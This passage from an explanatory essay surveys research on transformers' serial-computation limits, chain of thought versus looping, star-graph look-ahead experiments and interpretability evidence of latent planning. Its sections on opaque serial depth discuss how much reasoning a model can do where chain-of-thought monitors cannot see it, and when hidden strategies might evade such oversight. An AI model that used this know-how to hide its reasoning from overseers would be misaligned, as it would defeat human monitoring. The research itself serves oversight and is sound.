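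Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if a transformer also keeps a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, it falls within AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. Theorists have proved, without relying on a conjecture, that AC0 circuits can't track five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

All these limits concern inputs that can grow without end. Chess has a fixed board, so a shallow network could in principle contain Shannon's dictionary of correct moves, and the theorems can't establish how many moves ahead Leela's 15 layers can look.

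### Two ways past the limit

A transformer can gain serial steps by writing before it answers or by having more layers for longer inputs. For an input of length n, researchers have proved that these amounts are enough:

| Problem | Complete for | Written steps | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a finite-state machine, such as tracking five swapped objects | NC1 | Proportional to n | Proportional to log n |
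| Reachability with one-way links | NL | Proportional to n² | Proportional to log n |
| Working out the output of a given circuit | P | Some fixed power of n | More than any fixed power of log n, unless NC = P |

P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size n. NC contains the problems that circuits can solve when their size is bounded by a fixed power of n and their depth by a fixed power of log n.

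Written steps work because the model can read its earlier results. To evaluate a circuit, it looks back at the values it has written for a gate's inputs, then writes the gate's output as the next token. Li and colleagues proved that T such steps are enough for any circuit with T gates. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P when the number of steps is limited to some fixed power of the input length.

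A very short chain of thought adds almost no computational power. Ten tokens with two options each can form only 1,024 chains, and a parallel circuit can check all of them at once. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) uses this argument to show that a transformer stays within TC0 if the length of its chain grows only with log n.

Layers are more efficient here. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed a transformer that solves reachability by doubling. For every pair of vertices i and j, it stores B_ℓ(i, j), which is true if a path of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j. Then

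B_(ℓ+1)(i, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true for some vertex k.

One layer checks every combination of i, k and j, and the next collects the results for each pair, so each doubling takes two layers. Preparing the input and reading off the answer take 18 more. A transformer with d layers can therefore handle any graph with up to

2^((d − 20)/2)

vertices. For d = 40 this is 2^10 = 1,024 vertices, and for d = 60 it is 2^20 = 1,048,576. Twenty extra layers multiply the size of the graph by about a thousand. (The formula is slightly cautious, and the exact layer count allows twice as many vertices at both depths.) Extra width can't replace these layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input length.

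The construction needs a lot of space. A graph with n vertices takes n² tokens to write out, plus n³ blank tokens for working. With 1,024 vertices, that is more than a billion blanks. A context of one million tokens fits a graph of at most 99 vertices, and 32 layers are enough for a graph that size, so the model would reach its context limit long before it needed more layers.

Sokoban shows the same trade-off. The small level has 1,680 arrangements, so eleven doublings, or 40 layers, would be enough to determine whether it is solvable. An open level with four boxes has 38 million arrangements and would need only 70 layers, but about 5 × 10^22 blank tokens. A practical network therefore has to search just a few promising sequences of moves, and longer sequences take more serial steps unless the network finds a shortcut.

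### Loops compared with written steps

A looped model updates every token on each loop, while a model that writes out its reasoning adds only one token per step. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) describes a computation by its size, the total number of operations, and its depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. A knockout tournament with 1,024 players has a size of 1,023 matches but a depth of ten rounds. The number of loops a model needs grows with depth, while the number of written steps may grow with size.

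Xu and Sato proved that looping is more powerful than chain of thought at equal step counts when the number of steps is a fixed power of log n, where n is the input length. The proof assumes that the classes of circuits with the corresponding depths differ, which is another unproved conjecture. It also requires the looped model to be large enough to hold all the parallel work, and it allows different weights for each input length.

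They also trained small models on four problems that parallelise well:

| Task | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a sequence of 64 group elements | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Reachability | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Edit distance between two strings | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

Looping did better than written steps in every comparison at eight steps, but 64 written steps beat eight loops on two of the tasks. A loop also takes more computation than a written step, because it recomputes the whole sequence while a written step computes only one new token. Xu and Sato defend comparing equal numbers of steps by arguing that a loop and a written step take about the same time on modern hardware.

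Written reasoning has the advantage when a problem calls for random trials. To estimate how many settings of some switches satisfy a set of conditions, a model can write down random settings, check them and average the results. The looped models in the comparison choose randomly only when they output a token, so their internal steps can't run such trials. Xu and Sato proved that written reasoning can solve some approximate counting and sampling problems that these looped models can't, assuming that randomness makes some such problems easier. The advantage seems to come from the randomness rather than the words, so feeding random numbers into the loops might remove it.

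### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that progress in reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if it belongs to NC and inherently serial if it doesn't. By this definition, reachability is parallel, even though a fixed-depth transformer probably can't solve it. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so it is inherently serial if NC is smaller than P, as most theorists believe.

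Their result closest to planning is a proof that, in certain decision problems, even choosing approximately the best action is inherently serial. They constructed these problems for this purpose, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary decisions have the same structure.

Liu and colleagues also cite experiments with trained systems. In one, a network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid better than a network with four layers of 4,096 units. In another, language models did better on mathematics with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among several shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens. These experiments are more informative than their example of a Hex program that improves with more tree search, because extra search increases the total computation as well as the number of serial steps.

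The case for the hypothesis is weaker for everyday planning than for exact simulation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern worst cases, that a parallel method may solve most practical cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. A driver can choose a lane without predicting the exact position of every car an hour later. For problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of total computation, which more serial steps won't reduce. The result on logarithmic depth is another reason for caution, since a few dozen layers are already enough for large graphs.

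### Steps that nobody can read

Developers monitor language models partly by reading their chains of thought, so it matters how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth in March 2026 to measure this. It is the longest chain of simple operations between two human-readable points in a computation, counted in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same outputs. Using circuits avoids arguments about what counts as a layer. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the upper bound is 11,662 operations at the longest input it accepts. A longer chain of thought doesn't raise this bound, because each written token counts as readable.

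The number of serial steps that recurrence adds depends on which layer receives the internal state. Suppose a model has 80 layers and processes 1,000 tokens. If each layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next token, the longest path crosses 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, or about 1,080 steps. If the top layer passes its state back to the bottom layer for every new token, the longest path is 80,000 steps. The DRC has this second kind of recurrence, and the 45 layers it gains from five thinking steps contain no readable text. A permanent memory of unreadable activations would remove any fixed limit on serial steps, because a model could keep adding to earlier work.

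Which points count as readable is a matter of judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November paper from Redwood Research, proposed a rule that developers can apply before training. A point counts if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, if its possible outputs haven't since expanded beyond that, and if nobody has modified the model to treat them as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of width d and an input of S tokens, the depth is roughly

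L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the width adds less than 5%. Running all 80 layers four times raises the depth to 27,520, which is more than that of any open-weight model that reasons in text, as Sheffield and colleagues put the highest of these below 17,000. If the model fed its internal state back for 1,000 steps without turning it into text, the depth would be 6.88 million.

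The rule doesn't account for later training, which can turn a chain of thought into gibberish. That gibberish still counts as readable under the rule, so a low score doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning.

DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text and refines it over up to 48 steps, passing both draft tokens and lists of numbers from one step to the next. Its opaque depth depends heavily on whether these intermediate states count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports an opaque depth 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if they count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. When the researchers restricted the numbers to information about a few likely tokens at each position, performance didn't suffer, which supports the lower figure.

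Liu and colleagues, by contrast, proved that refinement steps can't take a diffusion model beyond TC0 if each step is within TC0. Their theorem is about which problems the model can solve, and it assumes a well-trained model and an answer whose complexity doesn't grow with the problem. Engels and colleagues calculated an upper limit on path length, and a model with a long path may not use it well.

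### What training has to find

The limits apply to any training method. If reachability lies outside TC0, a fixed-depth transformer cannot learn to solve it in a single pass for graphs of every size, however much data it is trained on.

The constructions, however, only show that suitable weights exist. In Merrill and Sabharwal's reachability network, 15 layers only work out which vertices each token represents. Training may be unable to learn these layers gradually, because they don't improve the answer until later layers use them. Adding serial steps can also make training harder, because deep and recurrent networks often have unstable gradients, as Liu and colleagues note. On one tracking task, Merrill and Sabharwal found that trained transformers needed about as much depth as the theory predicts, but the training data gave the correct state after every step. A network that learns only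 from the final outcome of a plan gets much less guidance.

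## Can training discover look-ahead within a single pass?

To measure how much this lack of guidance matters, researchers use a puzzle called the star graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node:

```
      7 → 2 → 9
    ↗
  5 → 4 → 8 → 1
    ↘
      3 → 6 → 0
```

A model receives a graph's links in random order (8→1, 5→3, 2→9, 4→8, 6→0, 5→7, 3→6, 7→2, 5→4) and must find the path from 5 to 1. The correct answer is 5, 4, 8, 1. The labels are randomised for every graph, so memorising answers doesn't help.

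The only hard part is choosing between 7, 4 and 3. Nothing distinguishes these nodes until the model follows their arms to the end, so it has to work out later steps before it writes the first one. It could follow all three arms forwards, but tracing back from the goal is simpler. The goal, 1, comes from 8, 8 comes from 4, and 4 is next to the start. Once the model has written 4, each remaining node takes a single look-up. The depth of a star graph is the number of nodes on each arm, excluding the centre, so this one has a depth of three, and tracing back takes three steps.

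### Why next-token training fails

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained two transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 graphs of a given shape. The models learned to reproduce their training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is right 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five.

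The cause is teacher forcing, a training procedure in which a language model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. When the model learns to predict the 8 in the answer above, its input already includes the 4, so it only has to find the link that starts with 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

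The network soon learns to use the cheat to predict every node except the first one after the start. From then on, the only useful training signal comes from that node, and it is all or nothing. A network that traces back correctly for two steps but makes a mistake on the third outputs an unrelated node, so it scores no better than a guess. If the network has C candidate operations for each of l steps, training has to find the right one of C^l combinations, or 100,000 for ten candidates and five steps.

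Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this explanation in several ways. When they supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When they trained models to write the path backwards (1, 8, 4, 5), finding each node took a single look-up, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. They also replaced the answer tokens that a model normally sees in training with a dummy symbol, which makes the cheat impossible. Most models then failed to fit even the training graphs, but some learned the easier graphs, and these models got the nodes nearest the goal right first.

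Mamba's failure suggests that recurrence is no remedy by itself, as the flat LSTM's did on Sokoban.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same problem affects harder tasks, such as writing a story whose backstory has to fit a later resolution. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that this claim is unfounded or at least very limited, because small changes make star graphs learnable with ordinary next-token training. In one experiment, he hid some of the earlier answer nodes during training. If the 4 is hidden, the network must trace back one step from the goal to predict 8. This is an easier version of the task at the first node, so the network can learn the procedure in parts. He also made the task learnable by listing the links of each arm in order, and by training the network to predict all the remaining nodes at once.

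On this account, the lack of easier subtasks is a bigger problem than the cheat. Frydenlund's remedies worked on small graphs but became less reliable as he added or lengthened arms.

### Learning to search from mixed examples

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) used more varied graphs, in which paths can branch and rejoin. The networks had to name the next node on a path to the goal. In randomly generated graphs, this usually requires searching only one or two steps ahead, and examples that require more become exponentially rarer with each additional step. A network trained on such graphs did badly when the goal was further away.

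Saparov and colleagues therefore generated a balanced mixture in which every look-ahead from 1 to 20 steps was equally common and simple rules of thumb did not help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million examples then solved nearly every new graph. By changing individual attention weights and inputs, they found that the network stored, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could double from layer to layer. Training had found essentially the same doubling method that Merrill and Sabharwal built by hand into their reachability network.

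The learned version was not fully general. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more. Its layers often merged smaller sets than they could have, because the training graphs never required larger ones.

Larger graphs made the method much harder to find. When Saparov and colleagues added nodes to the graphs but kept the network the same size, the share of successful training runs fell towards zero. Using a bigger network didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger networks got stuck sooner and needed about as many examples as smaller ones to get past that point. A three-layer network that wrote out its search, including the dead ends, could learn graphs of every size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew.

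They concluded that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, but did not rule out that much larger models might manage it. The result may also depend on the type of graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that larger models learn to tell whether two points are connected more easily in a grid than in a graph of many separate chains.

Training examples that are too hard can even hinder learning. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can work out which nodes are connected as long as no two connected nodes are more than 3^L links apart, which is 27 links for three layers. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the network towards a shortcut based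 on how many links each node has. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the limit, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

### A ceiling on discovery

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) tested training without any easier examples. Every graph in a training run had the same number of arms and the same depth. The model had to name only the first node on the correct arm, which ruled out the Clever Hans cheat because there were no later nodes to predict. There was also no partial credit, since a model could beat guessing only by tracing the whole arm. The paper left out graphs of depth two, where the answer is the node linked to the goal.

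To compare graphs with different numbers of arms k, they converted accuracy a into a skill score:

skill = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect play. Xu and colleagues tested 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, and counted a depth as reached if the model clearly beat chance with any of these numbers. They trained the smallest network, which had 1.6 million parameters, from scratch. The others were pretrained language models, which they fine-tuned on the task.

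| Model | Training graphs | Greatest depth learned | Numbers of arms solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The small network's success at depth three qualifies the earlier finding of complete failure. According to Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the smallest graphs on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed had two arms and a depth of four, one step deeper than the small network could learn.

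Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, so they put three solved examples in the prompt, with written reasoning turned off. It beat chance at depths of up to seven, compared with five without the examples. This measure differs slightly from the fine-tuned models' ceiling, because those models nearly always solved a type of graph completely or not at all, whereas GPT-5.4's average skill fell gradually, to 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six. On graphs with ten arms, 26 correct answers out of 100 were enough to count as beating chance.

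During training, models first learned to name a neighbour of the start, which is no better than guessing an arm. They then either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the small network stayed at chance, it memorised its training graphs. This network has eight layers, and it still failed at depth four when Xu and colleagues gave it 32 layers, so a shortage of serial steps can't explain its failures. More width and more attention heads did not help.

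The comparison between models is harder to interpret. GPT-4o learned from only 100 graphs, and Xu and colleagues can't rule out that it would reach greater depths with more. The successes are also irregular. At depth five, GPT-4o solved graphs with ten arms but not with four, and Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four and five arms but not with two. If the models lacked the capacity for five steps, we would expect the graphs with fewer arms to be easier. Finding the procedure seems instead to depend partly on luck, with the chance of success falling quickly with each extra step.

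### Finding a procedure and running it

A model may be able to execute a strategy that it does not discover in training. Xu and colleagues found that models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight stayed at chance, while models trained only on depth five beat chance at those depths. (The paper gives eight as the limit, though its account of GPT-4o implies nine.) These models were evidently capable of more than five steps, but training only on the deeper graphs did not produce that ability.

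Execution is also limited. In 95% of its mistakes, Qwen2.5-7B picked a node on the correct arm but not the first one, as we would expect if the model traces back from the goal and stops too early.

When Xu and colleagues trained the language models to write the path from the goal back to the start, the models needed only about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at depth 20. Each node can be found with a single look-up from the one before. But this training also showed the models the procedure step by step, so the result combines the benefits of writing and being taught. Writing the path backward is also easier than the kind of writing Saparov and colleagues tested, because tracing back along an arm never leads to a dead end.

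Another experiment separates the two benefits better. Xu and colleagues taught the small network to write the whole backward path, then removed the written steps one at a time until it had to name the first node immediately. With two arms, the network reached depth six, twice the depth it had reached when trained on final answers alone. So after gradual training, it could store a six-step procedure in its weights and carry it out in a single pass. With three or more arms, it still failed at depth four, which they attribute to the network's small size.

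The same distinction explains why Saparov and colleagues' success at 20 steps is consistent with the ceiling. Their training mixture included graphs that needed only one step, others that needed two or three, and so on, and each extra step reuses an operation the network already has. With ten candidate operations per step, finding five steps together means searching 100,000 combinations, but finding them one at a time takes at most 50 tries. Xu and colleagues' models had to find the whole sequence before any part of it helped.

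Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a result of this kind for a task in which a model has to combine k rearrangements given in the prompt with k hidden ones. A transformer needs only about log k layers to represent the solution. But if every training example has full length, a broad class of methods that learn from averages over the data need either exponentially many examples or exponentially many queries as k grows. If the data includes shorter cases, gradient descent can learn the task efficiently, and the shorter cases don't have to come first.

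This supports the earlier argument that training finds a planner only if partial foresight earns something.

### Changing what the model predicts

Another remedy is to train the network to predict further ahead. In multi-token prediction, extra outputs predict later tokens while the main output predicts the next one. After training, the model can run without the extra outputs and write one token at a time as usual.

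*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on star graphs with two arms and a depth of four. Accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training, however much data was used, but reached 100% with one extra predicted token and 500,000 examples.

The next experiment used trees that branch at every node on the path, so that seeing the previous node never reveals the next. Ordinary training now improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so its advantage doesn't come only from blocking the Clever Hans cheat. The benefit varied a lot on other puzzles. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, where a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, and from 10.4% to 87.5% on finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

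Huang and colleagues also proved why a tiny transformer learns to reason backwards under this objective. Their graph has two arms with one node between the start and each end, and the prompt finishes with the goal followed by the start. The solution takes two layers:

1. Each position looks at the token just before it. The last position therefore picks up the goal, and the end of each link picks up the node where that link begins.
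2. The last position finds the link that ends at the goal and reads off where it begins. That node is the answer.

The extra output has to predict the token after next, which in this graph is always the goal. In the simplified model, this output reads directly from the first layer, so it gives that layer a clear training signal to attend to the preceding token. With next-token prediction alone, the signal reaches the first layer only through an untrained second layer. Huang and colleagues proved that this indirect signal pushes the first layer's attention away from the preceding token and towards the list of links, where the answer might be.

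The proof assumes a very convenient case in which the goal always sits just before the start, several weights stay at zero, and the second layer learns only after the first has finished. The graph also has a depth of two, a depth that Xu and colleagues excluded because it needs no real look-ahead. Huang and colleagues did find similar attention patterns in experiments with a standard eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs, but the proof does not cover those results.

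Multi-token prediction doesn't always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on star graphs with five arms and a path length of five, even when the model predicted four upcoming tokens. A model trained to rank upcoming tokens by proximity solved the same graphs perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state and reached nearly 100% accuracy on every star graph they tried.

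*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) also added recurrence. Before certain tokens, the model feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps, and training compares each step with one of the tokens to come. The model did substantially better than ordinary models on mazes and Sudoku, but it no longer chooses every token in a single pass.

These methods use training targets chosen to reward information about the future, but they don't build in a search procedure. Their success suggests that the training signal, not the transformer, was the main obstacle on small star graphs. Some large language models, including DeepSeek-V3, are trained with a form of multi-token prediction, so failures under pure next-token training may not apply to them.

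### What the proofs of learned search assume

Two proofs from 2026 concern depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck, then returns to the most recent node with an untried branch and continues from there.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, constructed a transformer with k layers that checks, before each move, whether a neighbouring node leads to the goal within a limited distance. For k of at least 3, it looks ahead

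1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, which gives 2 steps for three layers and 129 for ten. Nobody has shown that training finds this network. What Ma and Sojoudi proved to be learnable is a two-layer network that writes down every move of its search, dead ends included, and so only ever has to work out the next one.

The learning proof also relies on a training setup that makes the task much easier. The first layer and part of the second are already in place, the starting weights have a special pattern, and the data consists of correct search steps on a single small graph with its labels shuffled in every possible way. With this setup, the network learns to search any graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, it chose a correct move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

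*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer agent that receives no correct moves to copy. The agent moves through a hidden tree in which every node has either k branches or none. At each step it observes which node it has reached and whether that node is a junction, a dead end or the goal, and it earns a reward only at the goal. Yang and colleagues proved that training can produce two attention heads that work together. One keeps track of the branches the agent has already tried, and the other makes it turn back at dead ends.

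This proof also depends on easy cases. The agent trains first on trees one level deep and then on trees two levels deep. After the first stage, its success rate on deeper trees still falls exponentially with depth, because it hasn't learned to leave a junction whose branches are all exhausted. After the second, it succeeds almost every time on trees of any depth up to a chosen limit. Starting with a deep tree would give it almost nothing to learn from. With three branches at each junction, an agent that moves down at random reaches a goal ten levels below only once in 59,049 attempts. The rules also help, because an episode ends as soon as the agent repeats an action at the same node.

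Neither result is about look-ahead within a single pass. Yang and colleagues' agent finds out where a branch leads by following it, which works because the agent can always come back. In Sokoban, the same method would test a move by pushing a box against a wall, which the agent could not undo.

### How far star graphs stand for planning

A star graph contains only one real decision, and a model can make it by tracing back from the goal, without comparing alternatives. Solving a star graph shows look-ahead but is weak evidence of planning in the sense used here, which also requires evaluating where possible actions lead. Most planning problems don't have a single path back from the goal, and often they don't have a single goal.

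Researchers disagree about what failure on the task means. Xu and colleagues regard star graphs as close to the simplest possible case, so a model that can't discover a strategy there is unlikely to discover one elsewhere. Frydenlund thinks this simplicity makes the task hard to learn, because it leaves no smaller problems to learn from. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a "minimal textbook adversarial example" to next-token learning, which suggests the task is far from typical.

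The evidence favours Frydenlund's view of training. Networks learn to look much further ahead when their training data includes shorter cases, as most real data does and as the chess and Sokoban data did. However, a natural mixture may contain too few deep problems. This happened with Saparov and colleagues' random graphs, where a network learned to look one or two steps ahead and did badly beyond that.

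Xu and colleagues see the ceiling as support for overseeing models by reading their written reasoning, since a model that can't plan deeply in a single pass has to write its plans down. Their results suggest that a model is unlikely to discover a long hidden strategy when training rewards only complete success. They are much weaker evidence against hidden strategies in models that have practised shorter versions of the same problem, or that learned a strategy in writing before training removed the written steps.

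## Do larger language models plan before they write?

Language models train on text where it helps to look ahead, sometimes by one word and sometimes by several. Choosing between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, while the start of a line of verse may depend on a rhyme eight words later. The star-graph experiments suggest that this mixture could teach a model to look ahead within a single pass, because it includes easy cases. Reading future words from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model has learned to look ahead, since a probe would also succeed on a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where each number determines the ones that follow.

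*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives a more realistic example, the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital's name, so representing "Austin" doesn't affect that choice.

### Preparation or useful leftovers

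*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why activations contain information about later words. One is pre-caching, where the model computes something because it will help with a later word, even though it doesn't help with the next one. The other is breadcrumbs, where the model computes only what helps with the next word, and this happens to be useful later too. For example, if a model represents the scene of a story as a kitchen, that helps with the next word and with many words after it.

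Pre-caching is possible because a transformer reads its activations at earlier words when it predicts later ones. Let ℓ_j be the prediction error at word j, and let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at word i. The training signal adds up

∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i for every pair with i ≤ j.

The terms with i = j improve the model's current prediction, while those with i < j reward work at word i that helps only at word j. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the i < j terms. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never rewards it for preparing them for later words, so the gap between its performance and a normal model's measures how much pre-caching helps.

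They first built a task that is hard to do without preparation. The model receives a random number x at each step and must usually return it, but with probability p it must instead return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer has trouble computing ten sines at once, but it can compute each one when the number arrives and add them up later. With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that the task never uses a given sine. The normally trained model computed the sines in advance anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering 0.

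On ordinary text, pre-caching made little difference to GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The average error was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct next token about 11% less probability. A model that couldn't read earlier words had an error of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier words therefore came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. However, those models had already been trained normally before the myopic training began.

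In March 2026, a test on a newer model favoured breadcrumbs more directly. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied the features of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. A feature is a pattern of activations that ideally stands for a single concept. They erased one feature at a time and computed

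Q = total change in the predictions of later tokens / change in the prediction of the next token.

A high Q suggests that the feature mainly serves later tokens. They then trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features it used. The map relied less on features with a high Q than on the others, which is evidence against pre-caching as the explanation for the model's look-ahead. Many features with extreme values of Q, high or low, were related to code or other formal structure.

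Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and it is for ordinary text over a few tokens, but a model that planned only in the rare places where planning is needed would barely affect the average. Pre-caching did matter when they trained tiny models on children's stories, where myopic training raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29. The models learned simple grammar about equally well with or without myopic training, so preparation seems to help with more complex properties of a story.

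Pre-caching also requires less than planning does. In the sine task, the model prepares for later outputs without ever affecting what it outputs in the meantime. To find planning, researchers need a task in which the choice of a later word should affect the words before it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are such a task, because a good second line has to lead naturally to its last word. They also produce much stronger signs of look-ahead than ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes predicting ordinary text eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far better.

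In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

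When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. The edit changed the structure of the line as well as the rhyming word. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the edits worked only when made at the line break.

This is good evidence that a future word shaped the words leading up to it. That "rabbit" and "habit" were both present also suggests the model had more than one ending available. But the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out how each line would turn out and chose the better one, so it is clearer evidence of planning than of search.

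How often this happens is uncertain. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the evidence consists of a few examples from a private model, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment.

### "An" before "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, published in April 2026, studies five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the paper, latent planning requires a representation that causes a later word (forward planning) and also makes the words before that word fit it (backward planning). "Austin" in the sentence about Texas meets only the forward planning condition.

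The paper's main task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model can choose "an" reliably only if it has already selected a word that starts with a vowel. The dataset has 458 such descriptions, of which 105 require "an".

All five models usually got "a" right, which shows little because "a" is the more common answer. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote "a" every time. Among the larger models, accuracy on "an" rose smoothly with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

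Some of the smaller models failed even when they could find the later word. In another task, the prompt said that there were five dogs and that four of them left, and the model had to continue with "is 1". Some of the smaller models calculated the 1 correctly but did not use it in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then looked for features that represented the planned word and were active just before the model wrote the article. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Erasing these features in cases the model had got right made it less likely to write "an". When the researchers instead multiplied them by five in cases it had got wrong, it became much more likely to write "an", but multiplying random features did not help. Neither edit made much difference where the answer was "a", probably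 because a model can get those cases right by defaulting to "a".

The edits also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models therefore have a weaker version of the mechanism, even though they often fail the task. When they failed on "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. The two smallest models rarely had any active planning features.

One objection is that "accountant" and "an" may simply have similar representations, so that promoting one promotes the other without any planning. To test this, the researchers multiplied the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The benefit largely disappeared, so the effect must pass through intermediate features such as those for "an". Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this explains less well why the 14-billion-parameter model also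 succeeded with "is 1 dog".

These results are good evidence of latent planning, but only over the shortest possible distance, because the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects. The models also did worse on a Spanish version of the task, in which they had to choose "el" or "la" to match the gender of a noun.

### Rhymes in open models

The same researchers found much less planning when the Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line.

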